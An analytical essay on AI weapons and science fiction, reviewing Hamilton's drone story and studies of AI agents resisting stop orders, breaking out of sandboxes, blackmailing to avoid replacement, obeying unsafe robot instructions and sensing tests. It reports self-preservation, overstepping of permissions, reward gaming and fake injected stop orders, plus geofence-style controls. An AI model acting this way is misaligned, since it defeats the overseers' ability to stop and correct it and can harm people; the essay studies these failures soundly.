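Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a summit that the Royal Aeronautical Society held in London on 23 and 24 May. *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, Robinson and Bridgewater's report for the Society, covered his talk under the heading "AI – is Skynet here already?"

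In their account, the drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator gave the final yes or no. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so every "no" cost it points, and it killed the operator. Hamilton said the trainers then took away points for killing the operator. The drone responded by destroying the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. (The drone in Watts's *Malak* also attacks the people who overrule it.)

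The story spread quickly, and on 2 June the Society added a correction, which The War Zone quoted at length in *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*. Hamilton said that he had misspoken, that the drone came from a "thought experiment" outside the military, and that the Air Force had never tested an armed AI this way, even in simulation. An Air Force spokesperson also denied the story. The War Zone pointed out that headquarters might not know about an obscure test at Hamilton's base in Florida. This weakens the official denial, but Hamilton was in charge of such tests and withdrew the story himself. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) had no details of who devised the thought experiment.

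Hamilton still said that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that its outcome was plausible. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had launched the Pentagon's AI centre, disagreed. In DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* (2023), he said the experiment couldn't have happened as described and that the Pentagon's review process would have caught it.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, was also sceptical but took the mechanism more seriously. He told DefenseScoop that trained programs often surprise people, usually by taking directions literally or finding a loophole in the scoring, and rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controllers. He gave the example of a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last brick fell, so that it never lost.

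### What the points reward

The logic of Hamilton's story is easy to check with numbers. Suppose a drone scores 10 points for each site it destroys, there are ten sites, and the operator forbids attacks on four.

| What the drone does | Score with no penalties | Score with a 50-point penalty for killing the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys and destroys six sites | 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator and destroys all ten | 100 | 50 |
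| Cuts the radio link and destroys all ten | 100 | 100 |

The penalty makes killing the operator worse than obeying. Cutting the link still yields 100 points because nobody set a penalty for it. The designers could add one, but they would also have to think of every other way to silence an operator.

The penalty for killing the operator must also exceed the points the system would gain by attacking forbidden sites. If the operator forbids four sites worth 10 points each, any penalty above 40 is enough. If the operator forbids six, a 50-point penalty fails, because the system scores 40 by obeying and 50 by killing the operator. The penalty must therefore be larger for an operator who refuses often than for one who usually agrees.

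Changing what earns points would be better. If only approved sites count, the drone gains nothing by removing the operator. But it might gain by getting more sites approved, for example by making a doubtful target look certain on the operator's screen.

The War Zone asked why the designers would use points at all when they could block attacks on friendly forces, for instance with a geofence, a boundary that the software won't let the aircraft cross. It also asked how the drone could have struck its operator without a person's approval if it needed that approval for each strike.

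The sums show only which behaviour scores highest. The drone would also have to meet several conditions before it behaved this way:

- Planning. It has to pursue a score over a whole mission. Most weapons in service don't do this. Engineers use scores earlier, to train software to tell a tank from a tractor, and in flight the software only compares images and steers.
- Knowledge. It has to connect the word "no" with a person in a particular place, or with a particular mast. A stored list of target types contains nothing of the kind.
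- Reach. It has to be able to get to the operator or the mast and attack without approval. Some weapons meet this condition, since a loitering munition that needs no approval could physically fly back to where it came from.
- Silence as permission. It has to attack the forbidden sites once the orders stop coming. Drones built to carry on through jamming come close to this.

The missing conditions are planning and knowledge, and without them a drone may hit its operator by accident but won't go looking for one.

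In a very simple world, a program can resist shutdown without understanding much. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a test with simulated agents that move around a grid and may face a shutdown on the way to their goal. Agents trained by standard methods did not accept shutdown, while agents with a specially modified goal did. The standard agents had no concept of an operator and had only learned which moves led to more points.

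This supports Hamilton's logic, but those agents' training environment included the off switch, and they could try things out there over and over. A drone trained in a simulator would learn that killing its operator was useful only if the simulator included an operator and let the drone shoot at them.

### Telling an agent to stop

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can meet the knowledge condition without any such practice, because their training text often mentions operators, radio masts and off switches. Companies now use these models as AI agents, which take actions to complete a task, such as running commands on a computer.

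*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such agents stop when told to. The researchers took recordings of agents working on programming tasks, cut each one off partway, inserted an order to stop, and looked at what the model did next. They ran 63,000 tests, combining seven models, 150 tasks or recorded sessions, six wordings of the order and ten interruption points. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator.

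The models nearly always stopped. They refused, delayed or kept working in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of tasks, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent on recordings of real developers' work. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B on one set. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 were at most 0.3 percent on every set.

Even a very low rate of disobedience matters if an army has many agents. If each of 100 agents has a 0.3 percent chance of ignoring an order, independently of the others, the chance that at least one ignores it is about 26 percent.

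Some agents checked the signature, got confirmation that the order was genuine, and still didn't stop. This accounted for about 61 percent of the failures in the developers' sessions. Many of the explanations the models gave were mundane, such as that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was told that it had used 95 percent of its budget and must stop at once, and it took this as a reason to finish the job quickly.

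These explanations sound more like following orders too far than like rebellion. The agents were told to do a task and later told to stop, and they gave the first instruction too much weight. But a model's stated reason may not be the real cause of what it does, and in many cases the models gave no reason.

Without the signature check, Qwen's refusal rate on the harder set of tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 percent, and Fable 5's from zero to 23 percent. These refusals are easier to defend, because an unsigned message could have come from anyone. To see whether models would obey a fake order, Biyani and colleagues hid one in files that the agents read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases, and Qwen in none. In general, the models that obeyed real orders most reliably were also the easiest to stop with a fake one.

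Armies face the same trade-off with drones, which have to accept their owner's orders but reject an enemy's. A digital signature on each order helps a drone tell them apart, provided the order reaches it.

The tests leave out some of the more worrying possibilities. Biyani and colleagues gave the agents no chance to prevent the order from being sent, so an agent willing to talk its operator out of sending it would still have passed. They also tested only whether agents would keep working on an assigned task, not whether a model with its own aims would resist harder.

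Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes an experiment in which a language model controlled a robot dog. The researchers told the model to patrol a room containing a large red button that would shut it down. When the model saw a person press the button through the dog's camera, it interfered with the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real dog and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made interference less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

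Ten trials are too few for a reliable rate. Three failures in ten would be unsurprising if the true rate were anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent, so the real dog may have behaved like the simulated one. The experiment does show that a model can recognize that a person pressing a button will end its task, and can act on that knowledge. Hamilton's drone needed such knowledge, and current weapons lack it. The dog was unarmed, however, and the model acted to continue a patrol that its operators had ordered.

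### Going beyond permission

An agent can also disobey by doing more than its operator allowed. The best evidence for this comes from accidents in 2026 during tests of models' hacking ability.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounted this incident and reported three cases involving its own Claude models. Anthropic later found a fourth case.

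In all four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet. It gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

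Dividing the four cases by all 481 million records would give a misleadingly low rate. The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access and passed on only 9.2 million records, and in most of the rest the model probably had no real system within reach. Claude itself reviewed those 9.2 million, and an earlier, smaller search had missed the fourth case.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a higher rate in a much smaller test. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The Institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that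 affected real people and organisations.

Such incidents led Anthropic to change its judgement. In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 cited them in rating the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model as "low rather than very low". A company has little to gain from publishing this about its own product, so the admission is fairly good evidence that the incidents surprised Anthropic.

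Anthropic tested its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and other models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment with openings that a model could exploit. Pogorelec (2026) reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, which covered the model's release in November. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Claude Opus 5.5, another recent model, did so in 3.3 percent, so the improvement isn't unique to Mythos 5.2.

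The company tested its own model, but the drop is too large to dismiss as noise if the scenarios were the same. It should also apply to the version that ordinary customers use, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model with different safeguards. Still, a sandbox escape in 3 of every 100 missions would be a lot for a system connected to weapons.

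### Robots that obey when they shouldn't

Hamilton's drone disobeys when its operator says no, but robots controlled by language models often follow instructions they should refuse. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction sounds harmless but something in the scene makes it dangerous. In one, the operator asks the robot to clear a knife off a chopping board, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. The robot should decline and tell someone.

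Each task came in six forms, from a chat question about what an imaginary robot should do, the simplest, to control of a simulated robot arm, the most realistic. The information about the danger was available in all six. Models chose or carried out the dangerous action in 14 percent of the chat tests and 47 percent of the tests with the arm. They put the knife in the toy box in 4 of 240 tests that required a single answer and in 69 of 120 tests where they controlled the robot step by step.

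In 73 percent of the unsafe cases, the model had pointed out the danger before going ahead. If a model refused, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times without giving any new information about the hazard. Models gave in about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat.

The whole increase came from three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2 percent in chat to 80 percent with the arm. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 percent across the six forms, and two OpenAI models never rose above 10 percent. The difference is awkward for armies, because a machine that has to work without a data link must carry its model with it, and open-weight models are the easiest to install.

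Eleven tasks are a small sample, and none involved a weapon. *SayDo* still gives strong reason not to judge a model by its answers in conversation, because DeepSeek's model would have given a sensible answer to an officer who asked about the knife.

Obedience does not always make a machine safe. It would have been the better choice for the agents in *ShutdownMod*, but Alt's robots should have refused their orders. A designer can allow for both cases by requiring a machine to obey every genuine order to stop but letting it refuse orders to act. Machines can also be too cautious, and the safest models in Alt's tests showed signs of this on versions of the tasks with no hazard.

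### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Skynet and Colossus control nuclear missiles, and researchers have put language models in a similar position in simulations. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had models play out nuclear crises by choosing moves on an escalation scale, where tactical nuclear use began at 450 points and a full strategic exchange was 1,000.

All the models made nuclear threats. They crossed the tactical threshold less often but were still often willing to do so to achieve their aims, some much more readily than others. Full nuclear war was rare. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random escalation built into the game raised its choice to 1,000. It had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign (725) in the other. Counting only the outcomes would attribute to the model a decision it hadn't made, although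 choosing 950 left very little room for accidents.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, no model ever made a concession when it was losing, not even a symbolic one. At most, a losing model became less aggressive. The paper suggests that training may teach models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that the models may calculate that any concession would ruin their reputation.

The models did not disobey anyone by making these choices, because they already had the authority that a rebel computer in fiction has to seize. If American officials keep to their policy of leaving nuclear decisions to people, a model is more likely to advise the person who decides than to make the decision itself. An adviser that never suggests backing down could be dangerous even if it follows every order, because a leader in a hurry may consider only the options it lists.

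How a model plays a game is also weak evidence of how it would act in a real crisis. Nobody dies if the player loses, so people might play recklessly too. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation, which gives models more opportunities to show restraint than a game about a confrontation does.

### Are these tests realistic?

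Critics say such experiments push models into unnatural situations and then report the results as if they were natural. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of how to interrupt AI agents, takes the experiments seriously but accepts much of the criticism. It says the dilemmas are stylised, models often suspect a test, and nobody knows how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The experiments therefore show only that the behaviour is possible.

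The complaint about artificial dilemmas applies more to the robot dog, with its big red button, than to the recorded programming sessions. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript was a test. The recordings of real developers averaged 0.43 before the order to stop and 0.79 after it. Genuine transcripts from ordinary use averaged 0.81 with the same models, so the 0.79 does not show that the sessions looked unusually artificial. The hacking accidents are even harder to dismiss as artificial, because nobody designed them to tempt a model into attacking a real company.

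Another objection is that the models are only playing a part. A model told that someone is about to switch it off may continue the story as such stories usually go, since its training text contains many of them. This could well explain some results, but a model playing a part can still do real harm. The Claude models that broke into real systems had been told that everything around them was simulated. In *Star Trek*, the M-5 may have made the opposite mistake, taking an exercise for a real attack.

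The most difficult problem is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. cheema (2026) draws on Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, investigators found signs in the model's internal workings that it regarded the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't say how the suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

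Suppose that Mythos 5.2 was as suspicious in the sandbox tests as in the audit, and never misbehaved when it suspected a test. All of the misbehavior behind the 3.1 percent figure would then have occurred in the other 57 percent of scenarios, where the rate would be about 5.4 percent. That is worse than the published figure but still far below the 39 percent for Mythos 5. The audit and the sandbox tests were separate, however, so 5.4 percent is an illustration rather than an estimate. Suspicion may also raise the rate, since a model that thinks nothing is real might misbehave when it otherwise wouldn't.

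### From AI agents to weapons

These experiments tell us little about most weapons, which run narrow software. The Zaporizhzhia drone couldn't disobey an order to stop, because it had no antenna to receive one and no concept of an order. For such a weapon, a bad target list is a much more pressing worry than disobedience.

The results become relevant if a general-purpose model directs the weapons. Armies have reasons to want such a system, and the Pentagon's prize competition for fleet-command software is a step toward it. The drones themselves could stay as simple as they are now. The model would supply the planning and knowledge that Hamilton's story requires, and it would act through the drones.

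Whether the model could do any harm would then depend on the software between it and the weapons. *The Law of Stop* argues that a model treats even a firmly worded instruction as only one more consideration to weigh. It also argues, however, that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs the model, and that this program can block the action.

*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) treats the language model commanding a drone as untrustworthy and sends its every command through fixed checks that the model can't change. One of these checks is a geofence. In 62 trials, a model issued commands that would have taken the drone across the boundary, and the geofence blocked all of them.

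The same system has a weaker safeguard. If the model gives a dangerous command, such as cutting the motors, the server prompts it to confirm with a one-time code that the server supplies. No person sees the prompt. This may catch a mistake, but a model that an enemy has deceived, or one that gives its task too much weight, could still confirm the command.

A geofence would have saved Hamilton's operator and the communication tower if both had been outside it, regardless of how many points were on offer. Fixed checks work best on things that a simple program can measure, such as position and height. They can't distinguish a barracks from a school inside the permitted area, so the model, the weapon's recognition software or a person would still have to make that decision.

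On the scale used to grade the stories, AI agents have been shown in tests to ignore or obstruct orders to stop and to exceed their permissions. There is no public evidence of a weapon doing either on purpose. Full rebellion also remains "not shown", because the models in the robot trial and the shutdown tests were pursuing jobs people had assigned them.

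## Studies of the stories and their audiences

When a language model resists shutdown, one explanation is that it is continuing a kind of story from its training data. Some people make a similar claim about human audiences, that the public fears autonomous weapons because of *The Terminator*. Both claims assume that fiction is full of rebellious machines and that these stories change the people or models exposed to them. The evidence for this effect is stronger for language models than for people.

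### What the counts measure

Many later studies build on a catalogue by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and identified four hopes, each paired with a fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
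| Gratification: machines fulfil our desires | Alienation: people become redundant to one another |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the machines turn against us |

Each hope is linked to its fear by control, so an army that keeps control of its robots gets dominance, while one that loses it may get an uprising. Most stories about military robots that turn on their operators fit loosely into this pair of dominance and uprising. The American drones that Menendez steals in *Black Ops II* still give him power over others. Sheckley's watchbirds stop people from fishing because of a bad definition, which is hardly an uprising in the ordinary sense. Filing both under "uprising" would obscure the difference between capture, bad orders and rebellion. A list of themes also doesn't show how common each one is.

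Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, measured how much space different themes take up in films about robots and AI. They found 113 such films on IMDb and ran 565 pages of plot synopses through software that groups passages by words that tend to occur together. The largest of the six groups, which they named "antagonist", made up 27 percent of the classified text and came mainly from synopses of the *Terminator* films, *RoboCop* and the animated film *9*. The second largest, at 22 percent, came mostly from *Star Wars*, and they named it "support" because its machines help the heroes.

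The 27 percent is a share of text, not films, so a film with a long synopsis counts for more. It also leaves out the roughly one quarter of the text that the software failed to classify, so "antagonist" passages make up only about a fifth of the whole.

A bigger problem is that the software sorts by vocabulary rather than plot. Typical words in the "antagonist" group include "door", "gun", "truck" and "window", which could describe almost any chase. The software put *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which a computer uses nuclear missiles to threaten its makers, in a group called "institution", along with words such as "soviet", "president" and "government". Finding out how often fictional machines betray their makers would require reading the plots.

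In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a language model to list works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, and got 824 films, series, novels and science books. For each one, the model recalled the moments of decision, described what the machine did and made up alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions. People judged the answers to 51 of them, and where the judges agreed, their verdict became the standard.

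The fictional machines did what the judges wanted only 21.2 percent of the time. A current language model did so 79.4 percent of the time, and 95.8 percent when the researchers added a "constitution", a list of rules, to its instructions.

There are several reasons not to take the contrast at face value:

- The sample is small. Each question has one fictional decision, so the 21.2 percent rests on 51 decisions at most. Chance alone could move it by about 11 points either way.
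- The works were chosen for their moral crises. A robot that delivers the post correctly for thirty years wouldn't produce a question.
- The tasks differ. The fictional machine is judged on what it did, while the model only had to say which of several prepared answers were acceptable. Alt's *SayDo* tests found that some models point out a danger and then go ahead anyway.
- The model worked from memory and never read or watched the works. In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet launches the missiles to preserve life on the planet, although in the film it sees people as a threat to itself.

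Sermanet and his co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind, acknowledge the mistake about Skynet. They argue that an invented dilemma tests a model as well as one from the film. This is reasonable for testing models, but including invented dilemmas makes the 21.2 percent figure a poor description of science fiction.

All these collections probably lean towards works in English. *Untold AI* (2018), Sci-fi Interfaces' survey of AI on screen going back to 1927, warns of this bias in the survey itself and in IMDb, which Peiro and colleagues also used. UNESCO's worldwide film statistics cover only 1995 to 2015, and restricting the survey to those years would have removed about two-thirds of it. A language model's recall is probably biased too, since it recalls best what its training text discusses most.

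### Do the films make people oppose the weapons?

Even a perfect count wouldn't show what audiences take from the stories. The political scientist Charli Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, pointed out that killer robots on screen vary widely and don't always rise up. Viewers of *Terminator 2*, for example, see one machine try to murder a boy and another protect him.

Carpenter also tested whether the phrase "killer robots" frightens people, as critics of the campaign against these weapons had claimed. In a survey of 1,000 Americans, described on the blog Duck of Minerva, half answered a question about "killer robots" and half answered one about "autonomous weapons". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40 percent strongly opposed them.

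Carpenter and Kevin Young, a colleague at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, then surveyed 1,000 Americans about science-fiction films and autonomous weapons. They summarised the results in an article for Good Authority, a political science site. Respondents were given a list of popular science-fiction films and series and said which they had seen. Half got the list before the questions about autonomous weapons, as a reminder of the films, and half got it afterwards.

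Neither the reminder nor the phrase "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen many of the films were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the reminder strengthened this opposition among the most devoted viewers.

The link between viewing and opposition doesn't prove that the films caused it, because people chose for themselves what to watch. An interest in military technology, for example, might lead someone both to watch such films and to distrust such weapons. Suppose that half the population has this interest, and that the films have no effect on anyone:

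| Group | Watch many of the films | Oppose the weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in military technology | 60% | 70% |
| Not interested | 20% | 50% |

Three-quarters of the heavy viewers would then come from the interested group, and 65 percent of heavy viewers would oppose the weapons, compared with about 57 percent of everyone else. A survey would show this eight-point gap even though the films had not changed anyone's opinion.

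In Carpenter's polling, according to openDemocracy's *how scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition to autonomous weapons was most concentrated among the highly educated, the well informed and the military. If these people also watch more science fiction, that may explain part of the link between watching it and opposing the weapons. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they have measured. Surveys about other technologies, including AI in general, have also found that heavier science-fiction viewers are more favourable towards them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the genre simply teaches fear.

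The reminder is better evidence of cause because Young and Carpenter decided who got it first. It suggests that people's answers can change when they have just been thinking about films they know well. However, this result comes from a small part of the sample, where a chance difference is more likely.

The finding of no effect on everyone else also has limits. With about 500 people in each half, the survey could easily have missed a difference of two or three percentage points. A list of titles is also a weak substitute for a film. If almost everyone already knows what a Terminator is, a reminder would add little, even if decades of such films have shaped opinion. Young and Carpenter prefer a simpler explanation, that people dislike the weapons for reasons of their own. When asked to explain their views, only a few respondents mentioned science fiction, while most gave moral, philosophical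 or tactical reasons. These answers fit Young and Carpenter's explanation, although people do not always know where their worries come from.

### What people remember in four countries

Most studies of this kind have covered one Western country at a time. For *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (2024), Bode, Huelss and colleagues surveyed just over 2,000 people in France, India, Japan and the United States in December 2022 and January 2023. They had wanted to include China and Russia, but the polling company, YouGov, couldn't get legal approval there.

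The survey adapted four of Cave and Dihal's themes to weapons: dominance, uprising, alienation and gratification. When asked which kind of story had most influenced their thinking, people in all four countries chose dominance more often than any other theme. Uprising came second everywhere except Japan, where 34 percent said none of the stories had influenced them.

Ingvild Bode and Shimona Mohan give the Indian figures in a chapter of the collection edited by Bächle and Bareis. Of 510 people, 35 percent chose dominance, 25 percent uprising, 19 percent alienation and 16 percent gratification, while 5 percent chose none. (The journal article gives 9 percent for "none", and neither text explains the difference.)

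The survey's wording makes it doubtful that audiences remember the stories as advertisements for military power, even though dominance led and Cave and Dihal's scheme counts it as a hopeful theme. The survey described dominance as smarter and more capable weapons that could "both attack and protect the humans which created them", so somebody thinking of ED-209 shooting an executive could reasonably have picked it. The description of uprising was narrower, since it required a malevolent superintelligence that overthrows its creators.

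In answers written in their own words, respondents showed little enthusiasm for dominating other countries. Respondents, especially Americans, worried about the wrong people using AI weapons and about the weapons malfunctioning. These worries are close to the premises of capture and of orders followed too far. Bode and colleagues conclude that the Terminator may be less influential than many assume, and that researchers need a separate category for human malice.

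More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named particular works, mostly films. The most common were *Enthiran*, its sequel *2.0* and the superhero film *Ra.One*. A list drawn from English-language fiction could easily leave out all three. The Indian answers were also more positive than the others, and several people thought AI would help the army protect them. This agrees with a 2020 Ipsos poll in which India was the only country where a majority, 56 percent, supported autonomous weapons.

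Japan's best-known robot is the helpful Astro Boy, but Japanese respondents were overwhelmingly negative about AI weapons, and some objected to war of any kind. A country with friendly robots in its fiction therefore won't necessarily welcome armed ones.

The survey also asked whether popular culture had influenced people's views on regulating such weapons. In India, 57 percent said yes, as did 51 percent in the United States and 39 percent in France. In Japan, 51 percent were unsure. But when asked to explain how, between 42 percent (in the United States) and 76 percent (in Japan) said they didn't know. Many people seem willing to agree that films have influenced them without being able to say how.

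These questions require people to trace the origins of their own opinions, which few can do reliably. Bode and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to show cause and effect. The Indian survey was in English and online, so it provides little evidence about Indians who don't read English. About 15 percent of the Indian answers to the question about regulation were unusable, including text copied from websites and some apparently written by AI.

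### Imagining a disaster without expecting it

In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) distinguish what people can picture from what they think will happen, which surveys tend to conflate. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. Half the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024 and 2025.

When asked to imagine a terrible future with AI and robots, the students answered quickly and often used films as shorthand. One just said it would be like *The Matrix*. For a good future, they hoped for better healthcare or less housework, but their descriptions were short and stayed close to the present, with smarter homes and machines that did the dishes. More than half said the bad future was easier to imagine.

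Few participants expected the bad futures shown in films to happen as depicted. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six dismissed it entirely. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and they typically placed the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few had become more optimistic about AI in reaction to how negative the films seemed.

The interviews also suggest why it is hard to compare people who watch science fiction with people who don't. Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked the genre, yet 50 brought it up without being asked. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it anyway. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." If the plots reach people through jokes, memes and conversation, a survey that counts films watched will underestimate how far the stories have spread.

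In the later interviews, students relied less on films and more on their own experience of tools such as ChatGPT. They talked about misinformation and lost jobs. The same shift may not happen with views of autonomous weapons, since few people ever use these weapons and most will continue to know them from films and the news.

The study offers a plausible way to reconcile the other findings, although it wasn't about weapons and its sixty students, all in one city, can't represent a country. People may picture *The Terminator* when someone mentions a killer robot, but the film may have much less effect on whether they want to ban such robots. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss a warning about a real danger because it sounds like a film.

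### Language models as readers

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, including a lot of fiction. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026) cites a finding by Alex Reisner of The Atlantic that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books Meta used to train its LLaMA model were fiction, though most of those books presumably don't involve robots. The fiction in the training data matters for weapons only if armies let language models direct them.

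In May 2026, Anthropic blamed text that portrays AI as evil for its model Claude Opus 4's blackmail attempts in a test. Playing an assistant at a fictional company, the model had often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* reports that earlier models did this in up to 96 percent of tests, and that models since Claude Haiku 4.5 never have. The company now trains its models on documents about the principles it wants them to follow and on stories about AIs that behave well. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* reports that the company's researchers think the models most likely learned the unsafe behaviour from science fiction.

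The improvement is large, but it doesn't show what caused the blackmail. Stories about admirable AIs might improve a model's behaviour whatever had made it bad. Anthropic had started with several plausible explanations. Newer models are also more likely to suspect that they are being tested, which could account for some of the change.

A better way to find the cause is to train models that differ only in the text about AI in their training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four fairly small models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed, including villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained the last two on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for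 one model and well for the other.

The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. One action was what the model's developers would want, and the other was misaligned, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. Some questions came from articles and the rest from textbooks. The artificial documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions.

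| What the model read | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The text given to the models clearly affected their answers, but text about good AIs had far more effect than text about bad ones. Extra text about bad AIs added six points on the article questions and nothing on the textbook questions. Each question had only two options, so random choice would score 50 percent. The model given the extra text about bad AIs was therefore about equally likely to pick either option, which is worrying in an assistant but far from the hostility of Skynet.

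Companies train their models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After Tice and colleagues did the same, and told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the one trained on text about good AIs. The model trained on extra hostile text now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on many examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When they added the hostile text only late in training, however, the harm persisted.

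The experiment can't show how much of this is due to novels and films. The filter removed research papers and news about AI along with the fiction, and the artificial documents included lectures and textbook chapters as well as science-fiction scenes. Research papers about how an AI might deceive its makers could have as much effect as films. Each version was also trained only once, because training is expensive, and the models, which were too weak to carry out a plan, only chose between written options.

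### Does the villain have to be a machine?

*Story Imprinting* (2026) raises the possibility that models also pick up bad behaviour from stories about people. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on 6,000 short stories, none featuring an AI, in which one person helps another with an everyday problem. In 100 of the stories, or 1.7 percent, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the helper stays friendly but starts to give subtly harmful advice.

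Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations in which a user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. One user asked about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, and the model gave safe advice until the user insulted it, then recommended bypassing the breaker. A version trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice to rude users 0.9 percent of the time, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

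A model could have learned blackmail from human characters in novels, who often lie, take revenge and blackmail one another. This is a serious alternative to the theory that evil robots in fiction are to blame. Removing every story about a hostile AI would leave the human examples in place.

Models don't imitate every character equally, though. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on two kinds of story. When told not to do something, helpful characters began talking about bees, and dismissive characters began talking about crows. The model was more likely to talk about bees after training. It tended to copy the characters who most resembled a helpful assistant. When the researchers instructed a model to be unhelpful, it copied the unhelpful characters instead.

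If ordinary fiction affects models the same way, the most obvious villains may be the least dangerous examples. Skynet never helps anyone, so a polite assistant has little in common with it. Tasso in *Second Variety*, who helps a soldier before betraying him, might be a worse influence. This is a guess, because the experiment trained the model on thousands of very similar stories shortly before the test, while a single novel is a tiny part of a model's main training data.

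Sermanet and colleagues also used the fictional works to make their constitution, by having a language model turn the decisions in them into rules for robots. The raw rules needed checking. One drawn from *R.U.R.* forbade a robot to start violence against people "unless in immediate self-defense". Skynet could have used that exception to justify its attack when its operators tried to turn it off.

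Some people now produce fiction for machines to read. In parts of their experiment, Tice and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of stories about well-behaved AIs that a group called Hyperstition had collected.

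## How governments, armies and campaigners use the stories

Campaigners, officials and armies also use fiction about killer machines to win arguments about real weapons or to plan for future wars. They choose different stories depending on their purpose.

### The campaign with "killer robots" in its name

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants to ban fully autonomous weapons. It began in April 2013, led by Human Rights Watch. Critics soon accused it of taking its fears from Hollywood. Charli Carpenter, who had already surveyed Americans about the films and the weapons, interviewed leading campaigners and observed the campaign's main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016).

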